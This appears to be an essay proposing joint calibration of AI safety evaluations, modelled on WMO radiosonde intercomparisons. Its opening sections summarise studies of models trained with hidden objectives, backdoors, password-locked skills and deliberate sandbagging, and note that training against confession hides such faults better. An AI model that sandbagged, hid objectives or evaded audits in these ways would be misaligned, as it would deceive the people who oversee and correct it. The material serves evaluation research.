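Researchers have already used models with planted faults to test both human and automated audits.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Laboratories in a joint run would often have only query access too.

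Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) gave the same problem to an AI agent. The agent found the objective in 13% of its attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel attempts. A different agent wrote behavioural tests for models with various planted faults, and its tests distinguished those models from normal ones 88% of the time. The detection rate therefore depends on the auditor's task, since testing for a suspected fault is easier than discovering one without a hint.

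Two studies examined models trained to hide their abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to show a skill only when the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often restored the skill without the password. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and another team could not reliably identify which ones did. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the normal ones too. A joint run therefore needs normal models alongside the planted ones, or the laboratories will count false alarms as successes.

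Making enough of these models is expensive. If an evaluation detects the planted behaviour in 17 of 20 models, its estimated detection rate is 85%, but the standard uncertainty is still 8 percentage points. Planting a behaviour also requires fine-tuning access, which outside evaluators have for open-weight models but often lack for a developer's strongest ones. Whoever holds the deliberately unsafe models must also keep them secure.

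Planted models are better suited to measuring detection than to calibrating a rate. Suppose a developer trains a model to leak a file whenever a request mentions an invented company. One harness records leaks in 95% of such requests and another in 70%. The second harness may have missed some leaks, or its system prompt may have prevented some. The organiser can tell which if a program can recognise the planted behaviour exactly, such as sending the file to a particular address, because the program can then count the true number of leaks under each harness.

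### From planted to natural behaviour

Results on models with planted faults carry over to other models only if the planted faults resemble those that arise in ordinary training, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) used a model's internal activity to predict when it was about to switch to a planted harmful behaviour. The predictions scored above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the paper cautions that planting the behaviour might have made the signal unusually easy to find.

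*AuditBench* (2026) offers more direct evidence that the method of planting matters. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Auditors had more success with models trained on synthetic documents describing a behaviour than with models trained on demonstrations of it. Extra training against confessing made the behaviour even harder to find. If the detection rate depends on the planting method, laboratories cannot confidently apply any single rate to a fault that nobody planted.

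Laboratory tests of radiosondes have a similar limit, since a lamp and a wind tunnel reproduce only part of a flight. Weather services can check the laboratory result by flying the instrument. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to test evaluations on models with faults that arose naturally and were later confirmed by developers. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively. If a sycophancy test caught models trained to flatter but passed the withdrawn version, its detection rate on planted faults would be a poor guide to how well it detects natural ones. One such case would provide little evidence about other kinds of fault. Developers would also have to keep the faulty versions and let others test them.

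Until there are more such comparisons, missing a planted fault is more informative than catching one, at least when nobody trained the model to conceal the behaviour. An evaluation that misses an obvious planted fault probably has a gap that would matter for natural faults too. Catching the fault is less informative because the evaluation may still miss something subtler.

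## Side-by-side flights: how the WMO campaigns are run and what they found

Besides agreeing on a reference, the organisers of a radiosonde campaign have to persuade competing manufacturers to send instruments, have them all flown under the same conditions and accept a public report of the errors. Manufacturers have a commercial interest in the results because, according to MeteoSwiss, national weather services partly base their choice of radiosonde on them.

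### The rules

WMO's instrument commission adopted rules for such comparisons in 1994, and WMO circulated them again in 2004 to the planners of the Mauritius campaign. A WMO body must first agree to the comparison, and the Executive Council decides whether to include it in WMO's programme and budget. The Secretary-General then asks which countries would host it or take part. Once there is a host and a reasonable number of participants, the president of the commission sets up an international organising committee.

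The committee has to settle most of the design before the first launch, including the objectives, the site and dates, the conditions of entry, the statistical methods, any criteria for judging the results, and the plan for publishing them. The host country names a project leader, who runs the trial, analyses the data, drafts the report and sits on the committee. An international committee has to approve the analysis, which matters because the host country may have its own manufacturer, as China did in 2010 and Germany did in 2022.

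Participants describe each instrument's hardware and software in a questionnaire. Normally the committee admits only instruments that weather services already use or are considering using in the near future. WMO's feasibility study for the 2022 campaign advised against testing new prototypes. This restriction makes the results useful to buyers, but participants supply their own instruments, so a manufacturer could pick its best units. Similarly, a developer in a joint run of AI evaluations could enter a harness that it had tuned specially for that run.

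The schedule must leave time to test the equipment and train the operators. During the trial, the project leader collects all essential data in one database, in a common format, and checks them almost as soon as they arrive. Afterwards, each participating country can ask for the data from its own instruments, along with the reference data.

The project leader also checks early whether the agreed methods of analysis are working and sends interim reports to the committee, which can change the methods. The plan is therefore less binding than one fixed before anyone sees the data. If an earlier campaign covered the same question, the new one must repeat the earlier analysis but may add to it.

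The project leader sends the draft report to the committee and, where appropriate, to the participants, who comment by a deadline. If they raise serious problems, the committee can meet again. The published report must summarise every instrument's performance. The committee may also let only the project leader's team give conference talks about the results, which would stop a manufacturer from presenting only the favourable ones.

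### Why the radiosondes share a balloon

Air temperature varies with place and time, so two radiosondes on separate balloons measure different air. Suppose type P reads 0.2 K higher than type Q on average. On separate balloons, the difference between their readings might have a standard deviation of 1 K across launches. After 40 launches, the average difference would have a standard uncertainty of 0.16 K, almost as large as the 0.2 K being measured. On a shared balloon, the standard deviation might be 0.3 K, and the uncertainty would fall to 0.05 K. The two radiosondes would also pass through the same cloud and sunlight, which cause many of the errors the campaign is meant to measure.

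The rig that holds the radiosondes can be simple. In Mauritius, Nash and colleagues built theirs from green bamboo canes that they obtained locally.

Organisers also fly two radiosondes of the same type together to measure that type's random error. Both have the same systematic error, so it cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other. The difference contains only the random errors of both, so its standard deviation is √2 times the random error of one radiosonde. If that standard deviation is 0.28 K, each radiosonde has a random error of about 0.20 K.

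An error that affects both units on the same flight, such as extra sunlight reflected from a bright cloud, also cancels out, so the radiosonde type may look more repeatable than it is from day to day. The 1994 rules let organisers ask participants for two identical instruments but do not require participants to supply them.

For AI evaluations, the equivalent of a shared balloon is the easiest part to arrange. Several laboratories can test the same stored version of a model on the same items. Unlike the air, the model does not change between runs, provided the host keeps serving that version. Running one harness twice corresponds to flying two radiosondes of the same type together.

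### Nine campaigns since 1984

Weather services held the first international comparison at Payerne, Switzerland, in 1950, and the current series began in 1984. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) count nine campaigns in the current series in *林登贝格2022国际探空系统比对试验过程介绍*, their account of the 2022 Lindenberg campaign. Several co-authors work for a Chinese manufacturer that took part in that campaign.

| Year | Host | Main feature |
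|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Britain | Radar tracking for wind |
| 1985 | United States | Precision radars for height and wind |
| 1989 | Soviet Union | Soviet and Chinese radiosondes beside Finnish and American ones |
| 1993 | Japan | A new thermistor radiosonde as reference |
| 1995–1997 | Russia and United States | Humidity sensors, partly in a test chamber |
| 2001 | Brazil | GPS radiosondes |
| 2005 | Mauritius | A new generation of GPS radiosondes |
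| 2010 | China | Eleven manufacturers, three of them Chinese |
| 2022 | Germany | A full laboratory phase and independent operators |

The 1989 campaign had a similar purpose to a joint AI evaluation. The first two campaigns had compared mostly Western radiosondes, and WMO needed to know how much Soviet and Chinese radiosondes differed systematically from them. The humidity campaign a few years later found that chemical contamination made the polymer-film sensors read too dry, and that carbon hygristors became unstable in humid air or after passing through cloud. According to Nash and colleagues, the campaign showed that nearly all radiosondes needed better humidity sensors.

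### Mauritius, 2005

By 2005 manufacturers were replacing most of the world's radiosondes with new models that used GPS to find height and wind. WMO wanted to catch serious design faults before they became widespread. The organising committee chose eight types for the comparison and left a place open for a Chinese one. An American manufacturer and NASA then withdrew, and China sent only observers. The organisers found a substitute for NASA's instrument at very short notice.

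Six operational systems took part, from Vaisala, Sippican, Modem, Meisei, Graw and Meteolabor. Between 7 and 25 February the teams completed 62 successful flights. The organisers had chosen February, in the rainy season, to test the humidity sensors in both wet and dry air.

According to the report, more than 20 people from the Mauritian weather service and about 15 visitors took part in a typical week. Four teams of three prepared and launched the balloons. A software specialist built the database during the campaign and helped participants resubmit data when they had set up their ground systems incorrectly. Nash and colleagues say the campaign would probably not have completed its schedule without four extra people who had come with the remote-sensing equipment. Consultation with the participants continued for several months after the last flight.

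Resubmission is reasonable when someone has entered a wrong setting, but a participant who has seen how its readings compare with the others could report errors only where they make its instrument look bad. An organiser who allows resubmission should keep the original data and publish the reason for each change. The same would apply to AI developers who find a bug after seeing their scores.

Temperature, pressure and humidity readings agreed more closely than in any earlier WMO campaign. GPS heights were so accurate that in most situations a GPS radiosonde no longer needed a pressure sensor, since its software could calculate pressure from height. Nash and colleagues judged all the radiosondes to be of high quality but found problems in most of them. They asked manufacturers to consider whether their radiosondes needed water-repellent coatings on the thermometers, better exposure of the sensors,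 protection from contamination in storage, procedures for dealing with water and ice after passing through cloud, and a remedy for humidity readings that were too low in sunlight.

The errors that the Brazilian campaign identified in 2001 had mostly disappeared by 2005. The clearest case is GPS heights, which in Brazil had contained so many errors that the differences between systems were hard to interpret. The campaign probably helped, because it showed manufacturers where their instruments were wrong. The improvement doesn't prove this, because the technology was young in 2001 and manufacturers would have found some of the faults themselves.

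### Yangjiang, 2010

Eleven manufacturers, the most so far, took part in the next campaign, at Yangjiang in southern China. WMO also wanted advice on which radiosondes would suit GRUAN, so the campaign included research instruments as well as those in daily use.

Temperature readings agreed well at night and less well by day, when each manufacturer's correction for sunlight adds its own error. Several radiosonde types had large humidity biases. Yang and colleagues conclude that the best radiosondes came very close to measuring temperature well enough for climate research, but that humidity remained difficult to measure in the cold middle and upper troposphere. They also say that Chinese radiosondes lagged behind the best foreign ones in their correction software, mechanical design and humidity sensors at low temperatures.

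The organisers had also set up radars and other remote-sensing instruments, but used little of the data in the final analysis. WMO's planners later blamed limits in planning and staff. For the 2022 campaign, they advised choosing a site that already had as many of these instruments as possible and checking beforehand that enough people would be available to analyse the data.

Manufacturers from Russia and India did not take part in 2010, although their radiosondes make up a significant share of the northern hemisphere's network. The planners called this a shortcoming. Users of Russian data could learn about eleven other manufacturers' instruments from the campaign, but not about the ones that produced their data.

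### Lindenberg, 2022

The next campaign took more than nine years, from November 2014, when WMO formed a task team, to March 2024, when the final report appeared. The task team submitted its feasibility study in March 2016. WMO's *Intercomparisons* page dates the call for expressions of interest to November 2019 and shows that the pandemic delayed the campaign from 2021 to 2022.

Ten manufacturers from eight countries entered, including two from India but none from Russia. The laboratory phase began in February 2022 at the German weather service's observatory in Lindenberg. Yang and colleagues describe three kinds of test:

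- A chamber with known humidities from 0 to 100%, accurate to within 0.5%, checked the calibration of the sensors at room temperature.
- A cold airstream that staff could switch between dry and moist air measured how fast the humidity sensors responded. Two radiosondes could hang in it at once.
- The wind tunnel with a lamp that von Rohden and colleagues had built measured how much sunlight heats the thermometers.

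MeteoSchweiz reports that the campaign gave many manufacturers a unique opportunity to test their radiosondes in a laboratory. The tests also helped the organisers interpret the flights. If a radiosonde type reads too warm both in the tunnel and in the air, sunlight is a likelier cause than a mistake on launch day.

The field phase ran from 8 August to mid-September. After five training launches, which the organisers excluded from the comparison, the teams flew 79 balloons in four and a half weeks. Four further reference flights carried a frost-point hygrometer. MeteoSwiss had planned about 15 daytime and 15 night-time soundings per model. Vaisala's *WMO has published Final Report of the WMO Upper-Air Instrument Intercomparison 2022* (2024) reports that 40 per system were completed. With 40 soundings for each of the ten systems, the 79 balloons carried an average of about five participating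 radiosondes each.

#### Operators new to their systems

In Mauritius, manufacturers normally sent their own staff to run their systems. Only Modem's and Graw's systems were partly run by Mauritian and British staff without company supervision. For the 2022 campaign, WMO's *Call for nomination of independent radiosonde system operators/technicians* (2022) asked weather services to nominate people to run the systems. Vaisala reports that the operators came from ten countries and that none ran a system they already knew. Manufacturers' staff were due on site only from 8 to 16 August, while the operators stayed until 17 September.

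The results therefore include mistakes that ordinary station staff might make, which a weather service needs to know about before it buys a system. They may also include beginners' mistakes that would disappear with practice. The organisers recorded how often operators had to ask a supplier for help, and the operators rated six of the ten systems as particularly easy to use. MeteoSchweiz says two days of training is enough.

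AI laboratories could copy this arrangement with fairly little effort by running each other's harnesses using only the written documentation. If the second laboratory got a different score for the same model, the documentation probably left out a setting that affects the score.

#### Open analysis code

MeteoSwiss released the software used to process the flight data under an open-source licence and describes the steps in its documentation, *dvas_recipes.uaii2022 package*. The software first discards data from before the launch and can also remove data from the descent. It then puts all profiles on a common time step and shifts them so that readings from the same moment line up. If a radiosonde has no measurement close enough to a given time, the software leaves a gap rather than an estimate. By default, it then groups the results into layers 100 metres thick, up to 35 km.

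Open code lets an outsider see choices that a report might not mention. For example, the software defaults to GRUAN's definition of the tropopause rather than WMO's 1957 definition, which places it several hundred metres too low in detailed modern profiles. This choice can affect whether a reading is assigned to the troposphere or the stratosphere, where the accuracy requirements may differ.

### What the 2022 campaign found

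All but one of the radiosondes met the temperature requirement for weather forecasting, according to MeteoSchweiz and to Ruud Dirksen, one of the campaign's leaders, in *WMO's Upper Air Instrument Intercomparison 2022 results revealed* (Meteorological Technology International, 2023). Dirksen adds that the radiosondes met it in every layer of the atmosphere and that the laboratory results were consistent with this. Seven of the ten systems met WMO's standard for data formats. After flying through cloud, radiosondes could still differ by up to 4 °C. MeteoSchweiz nevertheless considers all ten good enough for routine daily flights, while Dirksen says "most" are.

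The two accounts appear to contradict each other on humidity. MeteoSchweiz writes that all but two radiosondes met the requirement, which would mean eight did. Dirksen says that two met the *breakthrough* level, the middle of OSCAR's three.

Both accounts could be right if MeteoSchweiz, which does not name a level, means the lower threshold level. A radiosonde with an uncertainty of 7% would meet the 10% threshold for specific humidity but miss the 5% breakthrough. Dirksen also said that the humidity result was consistent with limitations seen in the laboratory, which fits two passes better than eight. But the two accounts give the same count for temperature, and Dirksen's refers to the breakthrough level, so this explanation would mean that MeteoSchweiz used one level for temperature and another for humidity without saying so. Alternatively, the trade magazine may have dropped the words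 "all but" from the quotation.

Different levels seem the likelier explanation, but a weather service choosing a radiosonde should use the figures for each model in the final report, WMO Instruments and Observing Methods Report No. 143. A count of passes is of little use without the level, and the same would be true of a report that eight of ten harnesses "met the requirement" in an AI run.

OSCAR's requirements for climate monitoring were much harder to reach, especially for humidity.

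Two of the competing models, Vaisala's RS41 and Meisei's iMS-100, also supplied the reference (Diarra, Montoux and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison of M10 and M20 Meteomodem radiosondes relative humidity measurements*). GRUAN's processing replaced the manufacturers' own, so the reference was not simply a copy of their readings. But a factory calibration error in the RS41 that GRUAN's processing did not remove would also be in the reference. The campaign would then understate that error, an advantage the other eight manufacturers did not have.

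### Applying one result

Diarra and colleagues report that in the campaign's night flights, the French M20 read about 10% too moist near 10 km relative to the reference. In the campaign's report, a comparison of the average error with the scatter between individual measurements showed that the moist bias was mainly systematic between about 4 and 12 km, both day and night, so averaging over more M20 flights would not remove it.

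Their own study compares five years of French soundings with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The soundings were moister than ERA5, by about 2% at 800 hPa and up to 10% at 200 hPa. In the paper's public discussion, a referee thought it highly likely that the radiosondes' known bias explained much of this gap.

Diarra and colleagues replied that the bias could not be the only cause. Between 200 and 300 hPa, the gap grew to 20–25% when ERA5's humidity was above 90%, whereas the campaign had found the M20 generally accurate in cloud. They suspect that ERA5 is also too dry, because its model lowers the humidity to saturation as soon as a cloud forms. One member of the team works for Meteomodem, which makes both radiosondes.

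The 2022 campaign can't settle this dispute because it did not include the M10, the M20's predecessor. All the soundings at one of the two French stations came from the M10, and the other station switched to the M20 in March 2021. The comparison with ERA5 showed no major change after the switch, which suggests that the two models behave similarly, but this is weaker evidence than flying them on one balloon would provide.

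### What manufacturers changed

Some of the 2005 requests have led to changes in radiosondes. According to Yang and colleagues, six of the ten radiosondes in the 2022 campaign calculated pressure from GPS height, as the Mauritius report had recommended. The M20 has a heater that switches on in cloud to keep water and ice off the humidity sensor. Diarra and colleagues report that in the campaign the M20 did not read too moist after leaving a cloud.

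Other types still have the problem, seventeen years after Nash and colleagues asked manufacturers to deal with it. A campaign can identify and publish a fault, but WMO cannot make a company redesign its sensor, and the pressure to do so comes mostly from customers.

Yang and colleagues write that, after the 2022 campaign, WMO was due to send recommendations to its members and the manufacturers in 2024. These were to cover observation methods as well as instruments, since part of the error comes from how stations use the instruments. Yang and colleagues concluded that China should build its own laboratories for testing sensors against sunlight, humidity, wind and pressure, and set up a GRUAN station.

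### Sites, seasons and gaps between campaigns

Every recent campaign has used one site for a few weeks of one season. The three before Lindenberg took place in or near the tropics, where the tropopause is higher and colder and humidity is harder to measure. Lindenberg, a mid-latitude site, had easier logistics and an extensive set of remote-sensing instruments. WMO's planners expected a mid-latitude site to give equivalent results for temperature, but not for humidity. If a radiosonde type did better on humidity at Lindenberg in August 2022 than at Yangjiang in July 2010, the sensor may have improved or the test may have been easier. None of the three campaigns since 2005 included a polar winter, with its extreme cold and constant darkness.

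The campaigns are also far apart. Twelve years passed between Yangjiang and Lindenberg, and manufacturers introduced new radiosondes in the meantime. The French station that switched to the M20 in March 2021 had flown it for three years before WMO published the report showing the M20's moist bias. AI developers replace their harnesses far more often, so joint runs held as rarely as WMO's campaigns would mostly describe software no longer in use.

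WMO's list of upcoming and recent comparisons shows no further upper-air campaign. If the next one follows after the usual five to ten years, it will fall between 2027 and 2032. Comparisons of instruments that measure direct sunlight are more regular. WMO's list shows them at Davos in Switzerland in 2005, 2010, 2015, 2021 and 2025, which is every five years except that the organisers postponed the 2020 comparison to 2021. Because the location stays the same, no one has to find a new host and build a new site each time, as the radiosonde organisers have done.

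## Joint tests of AI models so far, and the design of a fuller one

Individual research teams have run many models through many harnesses, but it appears that no group of laboratories has done so together, with each using its own harness under agreed rules. The closest attempts were three exercises by the international network of government institutes and an exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, all in 2024 and 2025.

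### One model, three institutes

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, by the US, UK and Singapore institutes in October and November 2024. All three ran two public benchmarks, GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that can't be answered from the text, to check whether the model makes up an answer. The institutes knew that models already scored near the top on both benchmarks, but they wanted to learn how to test jointly rather than to study Llama.

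| Institute | GSM8K at first | GSM8K after debugging | SQuAD 2.0 | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | No separate figure | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | No separate figure | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

For GSM8K, every institute gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same examples, yet their scores were 6.5 points apart. The institutes then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their harnesses extracted the model's answer differently and set different limits on the length of its output. Removing those differences reduced the gap to 0.2 points.

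The 9.4-point spread on SQuAD 2.0 arose instead because US staff had spent extra time improving their prompt and the other two teams had not. Each score is correct for its prompt, so there was nothing to debug. Because the prompts differed in several ways at once, the scores cannot show whether the examples, the instructions or the reasoning mattered most. The network suggested that teams report the range of scores over different prompts, register their experiments beforehand and agree on how to report negative results.

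### Many languages, one harness

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and institutes or government offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. The models answered questions in conversation, and one language model judged their answers. The highest pass rates were about 99%.

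Agents did far worse in the third exercise. The network published its first results in July 2025, and the full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed. In one half of the exercise, two models, identified only by letter, worked through 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The tasks used simulated tools to test whether the models would commit fraud or leak sensitive information when tempted. Model A, a large closed model, passed 46% of the tasks on average, with a range of 33% to 57% across languages. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, passed 23%, with a range of 14% to 35%.

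An agent could fail a task without doing harm, so these rates do not show how often the agents did harm. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request and, in some tasks, if it could not use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in this second, technical kind of failure.

Two other models judged the runs, and people then labelled the same runs. One judge disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the people, though both were stricter in Mandarin. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. In others, the agent started on a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. The people counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judges passed it. With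 this much disagreement, the choice of judge could easily matter more than the choice of model. The people sometimes disagreed with each other about the same run, so their labels were not a perfect reference either.

Singapore ran all the main tests on one platform, Moonshot, so the results include no comparison between harnesses. The comparison between languages is also weaker than it looks, because each institute labelled its own languages, and a low pass rate in one language may come from the model, a strict annotator or a bad translation. Each result comes from a single run, in which a difference of 2 percentage points is about three tasks.

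### One setting at a time

The other half of the third exercise measured hacking skill instead of safety, but its design was closer to a calibration. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office ran this half with two other members, the UK and Australia. They tested two open models, E and F, on 40 hard tasks from Cybench and 79 easier ones from InterCode. All three started with the same tools, a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each then changed one setting at a time.

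Most of the changes had little effect. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. A higher temperature lowered Model E's success rate but not Model F's, perhaps because Model F's other sampling settings already excluded unlikely words. Doubling the token limit barely helped Model E, even though it had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Token limits had, however, been one of the two causes of Singapore's low GSM8K score, so a setting that has little effect in one test can distort the results of another.

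The exercise also gives some guidance on how often to repeat a task. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Repeats matter because, on about half of the InterCode tasks, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

The network does not appear to have held a fourth exercise in 2026. Its members wrote guidance instead. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they completed the first document around a July meeting in Seoul. They plan to turn to agents next.

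### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in what the index of Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes as "simultaneous alignment assessments". Each company published its own findings in August. OpenAI (2025) ran its internal tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported the results alongside those for four of its own models. Both companies switched off some safeguards that were outside the models and would have interfered with the tests.

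Each company ran its own test items in its own harness, so the exchange covered only two of the four combinations needed to separate the effects of the items from those of the harness.

| | OpenAI's items | Anthropic's items |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's harness | Tested | Not tested |
| Anthropic's harness | Not tested | Tested |

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of the items in OpenAI's test and 12% of those in Anthropic's. Anthropic's items may be harder, or its judge may be stricter, and nobody can tell which from those two numbers. If OpenAI then runs Anthropic's items through its own harness and gets 10%, the items account for five points of the difference and the harness for two.

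Comparing models within one company's tests avoids this problem, because every model gets the same items and harness. But even then, one complication OpenAI reports is that its staff found a set of hostile conversations by attacking OpenAI's own models and then replayed them to Claude, which might not share the weaknesses those conversations targeted.

The other complication was the automatic grader in a jailbreak test. The test disguised 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways each, and the Claude models scored slightly worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that the grader's mistakes explained most of that gap. The grader tended to mark a model as failing when it steered the user towards something harmless instead of refusing bluntly. Its mistakes affected Claude more often, so no single correction would have been right for both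 companies' models. OpenAI's conclusion favours a competitor, which makes it more believable.

The larger differences between models seem to have persisted when the harness and test items changed. VentureBeat reports that both companies found reasoning models resistant to jailbreaks and general chat models such as GPT-4.1 more vulnerable. OpenAI did not aim for an exact comparison and concluded that more standard scaffolding would make such exchanges easier.

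### What to measure, and on which items

In a fuller test, every laboratory would run the same items on the same models through its own harness. The organiser should first write down the measurand, the quantity to be measured. One workable definition is the share of a fixed set of items on which the model breaks a written standard, averaged over attempts, when the harness runs as its owner normally uses it. Needless refusals and technical failures, which were included in the safety score in the third exercise, should be counted separately.

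The organiser could instead prescribe one prompt, one set of tools and one token limit. Any remaining difference would then probably come from a bug, like Singapore's, and the bug would be much easier to find. But developers publish scores obtained with other settings, and readers want to compare those scores. A run can include both the laboratories' own harnesses and a common reference harness with fixed settings.

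If each laboratory brought its own items, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, the tests would cover more kinds of failure. OpenAI found some of Anthropic's more unusual scenarios valuable for that reason. The organiser can keep some of this variety by asking every laboratory to contribute items to the common set. The items should be unpublished, and each laboratory should deposit a hash of its harness before seeing them. Otherwise, it could tune the harness to the test.

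### Which models to include

Open-weight models are the safest choice because every laboratory can store the same file and test it again years later. The test also needs closed models, since a harness that suits an open model may work badly with a developer's strongest closed one. The organiser should ask for a dated version of each closed model and run all the harnesses on it in the same week, in mixed order, so that a change to the model midweek is not mistaken for a difference between harnesses.

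Models with planted behaviours can show whether a harness counts correctly. A laboratory might train copies of two open models to leak a file on a set trigger, and include the untouched originals to reveal false alarms. Two planted models are too few to estimate how often a harness detects hidden faults in general. An organiser who finds them too much trouble could use two more ordinary models instead, and would learn more about how harness effects vary between models.

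### How to run the tests

Every harness should test every model. The organiser could halve the cost by giving each harness only three of the six models and linking the results through the common harness, but this relies on each harness shifting all models by the same amount. It could easily miss an exception such as GLM-5.3's 49-point change in Codex. Later runs can drop combinations once the laboratories know which effects are stable.

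Staff from another laboratory should operate each harness, just as outsiders operated the equipment in the 2022 radiosonde campaign. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* set a similar rule for a Singapore pilot, in which a company could not test an application it had built or deployed. The harness's owners would make fewer mistakes with it, so they can rerun a sample of the items. If their scores differ from the outsiders', the instructions probably leave something out.

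The laboratories should register the analysis before the main run. The registration should state how they will treat timeouts and unreadable answers, how they will combine repeated attempts, which reference they will use and how large an offset has to be to matter. WMO's rules leave more room for changes during a campaign, which can be useful. In the third exercise, for example, the organisers had to rewrite the judge's first prompt because it listed only ways to fail. A short trial run before registration would catch many such problems. If the laboratories find a bug later, they can publish the scores before and after the fix, as the 2024 pilot did for Singapore.

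Laboratories should exchange logs only after all of them have submitted their scores. Otherwise they may align their harnesses before anyone has recorded how much their scores differed. Some developers will not want competitors to read their prompts. They could show their logs only to the organiser, who would then have to look for bugs in unfamiliar software.

Finally, the organiser should name each harness and model in the published results. The letters used in the third exercise probably made it easier to get agreement, and a commercial laboratory may insist on them. But a reader cannot use an offset for "harness C" to correct a published score without knowing which harness that is.

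### A plan with five harnesses, six models and 500 items

Suppose four laboratories each enter a harness and the host supplies the common harness. The six models are two open-weight models, a version of each with a planted behaviour, and two closed models. Of the 500 items, 350 are ordinary and may be read by all participants, 100 trigger the planted behaviour, and 50 are too hazardous to circulate.

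| Part | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trial run, left out of the results | 5 harnesses × 6 models × 20 other items | 600 |
| Main run | 5 harnesses × 6 models × 500 items × 3 attempts | 45,000 |
| Owners rerun their own harnesses | 4 harnesses × 6 models × 100 items | 2,400 |
| All laboratories rerun the common harness | 4 laboratories × 6 models × 100 items | 2,400 |
| Total | | 50,400 |

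The last row of reruns checks for differences outside the harness, such as the host or the model version.

Three attempts per item are a compromise. If a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of the ordinary items, the difference between two harnesses has a standard uncertainty from chance alone of up to 1.6 percentage points with one attempt, 1.0 with three and 0.7 with five. The same budget could instead cover 1,500 items with one attempt each, which would represent more of the requests users make. But when two harnesses disagreed on an item, nobody could tell whether the harness or the model's own variability was responsible.

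The owners' reruns are less precise. For one model at the same 5% rate, the difference between the owner's and the outsider's results has a standard uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points. Pooling all six models reduces it to about 1 point, which is small enough to detect a serious gap in the instructions.

Rescoring stored outputs costs much less than producing them. Having each judge also label the first attempts from the other four harnesses, except those on hazardous items, would add 54,000 labels and let the organiser separate differences in scoring from differences in behaviour. Experts would also need about 150 hours to label 600 transcripts.

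The cost depends mostly on the length of each run. The plan uses about 100 million tokens at 2,000 tokens per run. If the items are agent tasks that take 200,000 tokens each, it uses about 10 billion, which would cost $30,000 at an assumed price of $3 per million. Koc and colleagues made 53,100 runs for *ShellBench*, so single teams already work on this scale. Getting five organisations to agree on the rules will probably be harder than paying for the computing.

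### Who could host it

The international network has the most experience, and the UK is coordinating it in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Its members have the standing to ask developers for closed models. But some members maintain their own testing software, such as Britain's Inspect, and would be judging their own work. Members also have their own priorities, and NIST (2026) writes that its AI centre will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for sound measurement.

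NIST could also act alone. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which NIST evaluated seven applications from five organisations in three scenarios. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST has since announced a platform with exclusive test data for grading models in selected areas. Both projects put many systems through one evaluator's test, so a joint calibration run would be new to NIST too. Its AI centre has also stopped publishing research, which makes it poorly suited to a project that depends on an open report.

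MLCommons, the nonprofit behind *AILuminate*, already brings outside participants together to build benchmarks and holds prompts that no model has processed, but its own benchmark would be an obvious candidate for the test. Independent evaluators are another option, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about their independence as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with them. The developers could start soonest, since two of them have already run an exchange without a host, but outsiders would have little reason to trust their analysis.

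A network member that enters no harness of its own seems the best choice to run the test, perhaps with prompts from MLCommons. If every capable institute wants to enter, a committee from the other participants could approve the analysis, much as WMO requires.

### Confidential models and hazardous items

Developers want to protect their models, and evaluators want to keep their prompts out of training data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing arrangements protected evaluators especially poorly. An evaluator who tests a closed model over the internet has to send every prompt to the model's developer.

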